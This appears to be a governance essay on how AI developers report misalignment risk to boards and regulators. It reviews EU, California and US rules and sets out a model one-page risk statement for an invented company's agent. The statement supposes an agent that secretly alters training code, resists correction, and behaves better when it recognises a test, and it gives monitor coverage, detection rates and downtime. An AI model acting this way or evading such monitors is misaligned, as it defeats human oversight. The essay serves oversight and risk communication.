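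Doctors don't often check understanding in this way. Schillinger and colleagues (2003) recorded visits by patients with diabetes and found that doctors checked patients' understanding of only 12% of new concepts. Patients whose doctors did check tended to have better control of their blood sugar, but the study wasn't randomised, so those doctors may also have been better in other ways.

Teach-back would be easy to try in a boardroom. Before a vote, one director could explain what the residual risk is and what the estimate depends on, while the safety team listened for mistakes. But the people who write a safety case for misalignment may be wrong themselves, while a doctor using teach-back usually knows the right answer. A Nimrod official could have passed a teach-back test by accurately repeating that BAE Systems had finished its work. Without reading the reports, the official would have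 had more trouble saying which hazards remained open or what would happen if the "Tolerable" rating were wrong.

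## What should a report to a board or a regulator contain?

Current rules mostly specify who must receive a report on an AI model's risks and let the developer choose how to describe those risks. A developer can therefore meet its legal duties and still tell a regulator only that the remaining risk is "low".

### What the rules require

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What the developer provides | Main recipient |
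|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In effect; signing is optional, but the law behind it is binding | A safety framework, and a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A safety framework, a report with each new model, and summaries of the risk from internal use | The public and the state's emergency services office |
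| White House accord | Voluntary | Findings of internal checks and outside audits | A committee of the company's own board |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, revised in November | Evaluations by independent organisations | A new federal regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | The same, with approval needed before release | A new federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Access for government evaluators, who test the models themselves | A new federal regulator |

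The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing the code of practice, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Signatories must justify why a model's risks are acceptable, but they may express their estimates of those risks as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or numbers.

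SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't set a probability above which the risk of such an incident is too high. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

This gives developers a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, which makes it hard to show that a company has crossed them. Some companies have revised their frameworks since then.

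Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

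The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, and the companies "aim" to convene the board committee by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a committee that meets in January may have no audit to read. The commitments, as Mascellino and Stan describe them, also don't specify how to express the remaining risk to that committee.

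Three proposals in Congress would give a regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, so the Secretary would have to decide what counts as unacceptable. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

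The original FRONTIER Act, from July, was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the current proposals would override stronger state laws.

Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That is too few to reach the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate or the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. California may act sooner. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor-elect has promised to start work in January on new state powers, including emergency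 shutdown orders.

### A report's route through Anthropic

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Their colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, then check it for weak methods and missing evidence. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic sends the report, the executives' decision and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report.

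The internal feedback may be the most useful part of this package, because it comes from colleagues who understand the technical work, and a director can check whether the final report addresses their criticisms. Engineers objected on the evening before the Challenger launch, but their objections never reached the officials who approved it.

Directors also get information that doesn't depend on the people who write the risk report. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible violations of the policy, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report and could notice if it left something out.

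Directors normally see the report before they can read an outside reviewer's comments on it. When the policy calls for an external review, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report.

Outside review can take a long time. METR's review of the misalignment section of the August 2026 report came out 97 days after the end of the reporting period. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each release, so a board may have to decide when the last full report is out of date. A short statement written for that decision would help.

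### A one-page statement

No standard form for such a statement seems to exist. Ziosi and colleagues left communication and reporting out of their review of AI risk management to keep its scope manageable.

In the example below, an invented developer, Northmere, wants its AI agent to change the code that trains its models without a person checking each change. The board has already set a limit of 10 in 1,000 on the chance of the harm described. The last column shows the main support for including each line.

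| Line | Vague version | Improved version | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Please note the safety case for our new agent." | "Approve, delay or refuse unsupervised changes to training code from January 1 to June 30. We recommend approval. A three-week delay would let us monitor all of this work." | Practice elsewhere |
| Harm | "Misalignment risks." | "The agent secretly changes how we train our next model, and we release that model to 2 million customers without noticing. It could then leak their data or resist correction." | Judgement |
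| Estimate | "Very low, but higher than for previous models." | "There is a small probability of this harm: about 5 in 1,000 over the six months, and probably between 1 and 20 in 1,000. Your limit is 10 in 1,000. The figure for our previous agent was 2 in 1,000." | Experiments |
| Evidence | "We tested the agent extensively." | "Weak. The estimate is mostly the judgement of nine specialists. The agent made no secret changes in 3,000 test tasks, but that could easily miss something it does once in 5,000." | Experiments |
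| Monitoring | "We monitor over 90% of activity." | "Everyday coding, 36,000 tasks a month: a monitor examines every task, and 60 of 100 planted attacks reached a person. Training code, 4,000 tasks a month: it examines a quarter of tasks, and 15 of 100 attacks reached a person. The monitor was off for nine days in October." | Judgement |
| Key assumption | "Standard assumptions apply." | "The agent does not behave better when it recognises a test. If this is true, the risk is about 1 in 1,000. If it is false, the risk is about 40 in 1,000. We see a 10% chance that it is false." | Judgement |
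| Dispute | "Outside experts reviewed our work." | "Our outside reviewer sees a 50% chance that the assumption is false, which puts the risk at about 20 in 1,000. She would wait until we monitor all changes to training code." | Practice elsewhere |
| Withdrawal | "We will keep this under review." | "We will cut off the agent's access within an hour if we confirm one secret change to training code, or if the monitor is off for a day. The head of security can do this alone." | Practice elsewhere |

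The vague estimate is the wording Anthropic used for Mythos Preview in April. Every statement in the vague column could be true of Northmere, and a board that read only that column would have little reason to object. A board that read the improved version would probably choose the three-week delay, because the reviewer's estimate is twice its limit and full monitoring would take little time.

### What supports each line

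The format of the estimate has the strongest support. Experiments favoured printing a range beside a phrase, and writing "a small probability" instead of "unlikely", though none tested a chance as small as 5 in 1,000. The recommendation to print the board's limit beside the estimate rests on judgement, but printing it means directors don't have to decide during the meeting whether 5 in 1,000 is a lot.

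Experiments also support rating the quality of the evidence, because readers tend to trust an unrated claim as if its evidence were good. Calling the evidence "weak" may not be enough, since people can notice a warning without acting on it. The statement therefore also explains what 3,000 tests could miss.

Safety engineers already limit a safety case to a stated use, and the decision line should have the same limit. Choosing which alternatives to list requires judgement. If the report left out the three-week option, directors might think they had to choose between approving the agent and doing without it.

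METR's reviews are a good precedent for reporting disagreement. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* first sets out Anthropic's argument that a certain risk was very low in February 2026, then states that the report does not adequately support this conclusion. A director told only that METR had reviewed the report would not know about this objection. The reviewer should write the line that reports an objection, or at least approve it, because the developer has an obvious reason to soften it.

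The withdrawal line resembles practice in nuclear power, where operators agree safe limits in advance and must shut a reactor down if they can't stay within them. Agreeing the trigger early matters because a company that already depends on an agent will find it easier to explain away a bad sign.

The lines on harm, monitoring and the key assumption are mostly judgements. Nobody has shown that directors understand a risk better when they see it under two assumptions, but the arithmetic makes a good case for trying. Northmere's estimate and its reviewer's come from the same two figures:

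- Northmere: 90% × 1 + 10% × 40 ≈ 5 in 1,000
- Reviewer: 50% × 1 + 50% × 40 ≈ 20 in 1,000

They disagree only about whether the agent behaves better when it recognises a test. The board can ask for evidence on that question instead of more tests like those the agent has already passed. It should also remember that the 1 and the 40 are expert guesses.

The whole page is untested, and eight lines may be too many for a director with twenty other papers to read. Northmere could show it to two or three directors before the meeting and ask them to explain the risk in their own words.

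### What a regulator needs

A report to a regulator should give the same estimate and evidence rating as the report to the board, and describe the same dispute. If the two versions differ on these points, one reader has been misled. Some other lines of the report should differ, because a regulator has different powers and less access to the company.

**The decision** that a report to a regulator should describe depends on the regulator's legal powers. A regulator that grants licences needs to know what it is approving and when the approval would end. A regulator that only collects reports needs to know what the company has already decided and when the change takes effect, so that it can raise concerns in time. The three-week delay matters to both the board and the regulator, but the regulator has less reason to care what it would cost Northmere.

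**The estimate** should let the regulator add up risks across companies. Ten developers that each stayed within Northmere's limit could together create a risk of nearly 1 in 10 over six months. The regulator can calculate that total only if the companies define the harm the same way and estimate the risk over the same period.

**The evidence** needs more detail, because a regulator can't easily question the engineers. An annex should identify the model version, describe the tests, and give the dates and raw counts. If any definitions have changed since the last report, it should list them and give the results under both the old and new versions. Cotra argues that outside investigators should also publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views. Publication also makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator, a real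 possibility when six companies are choosing their own auditors.

**The withdrawal line** should state how soon the company will tell the regulator about an incident. A board can order the agent's access cut off, but a regulator may also have to warn other companies that use a similar system.

These differences are judgements based on what each reader can do. No experiment has compared a board's version of a safety report with a regulator's.

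### Objections

Summaries often hide detail. The Next Web points out that most coverage of Anthropic's August report led with the change from "very low" to "low". The outlet was more concerned about the lapse in the filters against biological weapons, which the report disclosed in Section 4.

To solve this, the one-page statement should be required to include the worst safeguard failure since the last report, as Northmere's does with the nine days in October. The report already had 186 pages, so making it longer would not have helped. Each line of the statement should cite the page of the safety case that supports it. Someone who wrote neither document should check that the two agree, to catch errors like the mismatched ratings in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

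**A candid report creates legal exposure.** After an accident, a lawyer could use Northmere's statement to show that the board knew about a 5 in 1,000 risk and accepted it. The SAFE AI Act may increase this exposure, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

But vagueness carries legal risks too. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A wide range for the risk, with an honest account of the weak evidence behind it, seems easier to defend under that exception than an unexplained "very low". Directors can also be sued if they don't ask about risks. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board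 had no system for overseeing food safety.

Lawyers should check the statement, but they shouldn't remove the estimate. If a company would be embarrassed for a court to learn what risk it accepted on other people's behalf, the board has reason to reconsider the decision.

A company can publish its mistakes and survive commercially. Anthropic's August report, which thezvi discusses, disclosed direct training on misaligned behaviour and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Three months later, according to Hashim and colleagues, Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. One very successful company's experience doesn't show that candour is safe for everyone, and investors may not have cared about the disclosures.

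Security is a good reason to redact the public version of a report, but a much weaker reason to keep the same information from a board or a regulator, who can be bound to secrecy. A public report that explained exactly which tasks a monitor skips would help anyone who wanted to avoid the monitor, including a future model trained on the text.

Readers of a redacted version need to know whether the missing material would change the conclusion. Anthropic gave METR the full text of its 2025 pilot report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR went further in its own *Frontier Risk Report*, stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A reviewer who can't say this should at least say whether the missing material makes the risk look higher or lower. For example, when Anthropic withheld its estimate of how much AI was speeding up its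 research, it could have warned readers without revealing the number by writing "The redacted figure is close to the threshold."

Some evidence will always stay private. Cotra acknowledges that METR described the methods it used to investigate an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, but did not share its prompts or code.

**Presenters choose favourable frames.** Northmere could make the same risk look small or large without writing anything false. Its agent would complete 240,000 tasks in six months, so a 5 in 1,000 chance of the harm in that period is about 1 in 48 million per task. If the company renewed the approval every six months for ten years and the risk stayed the same, the chance over the ten years would be almost 10%. A presenter would be tempted to use the per-task figure to win approval or the ten-year figure to prevent it.

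The board can prevent much of this by choosing the period, denominator and comparison before Northmere makes its estimate, and using the same ones in later reports. Six months is a reasonable period because the approval lasts that long. If Northmere thinks a different period, denominator or comparison would be more informative, it can add the resulting figure beside the agreed one and explain why.
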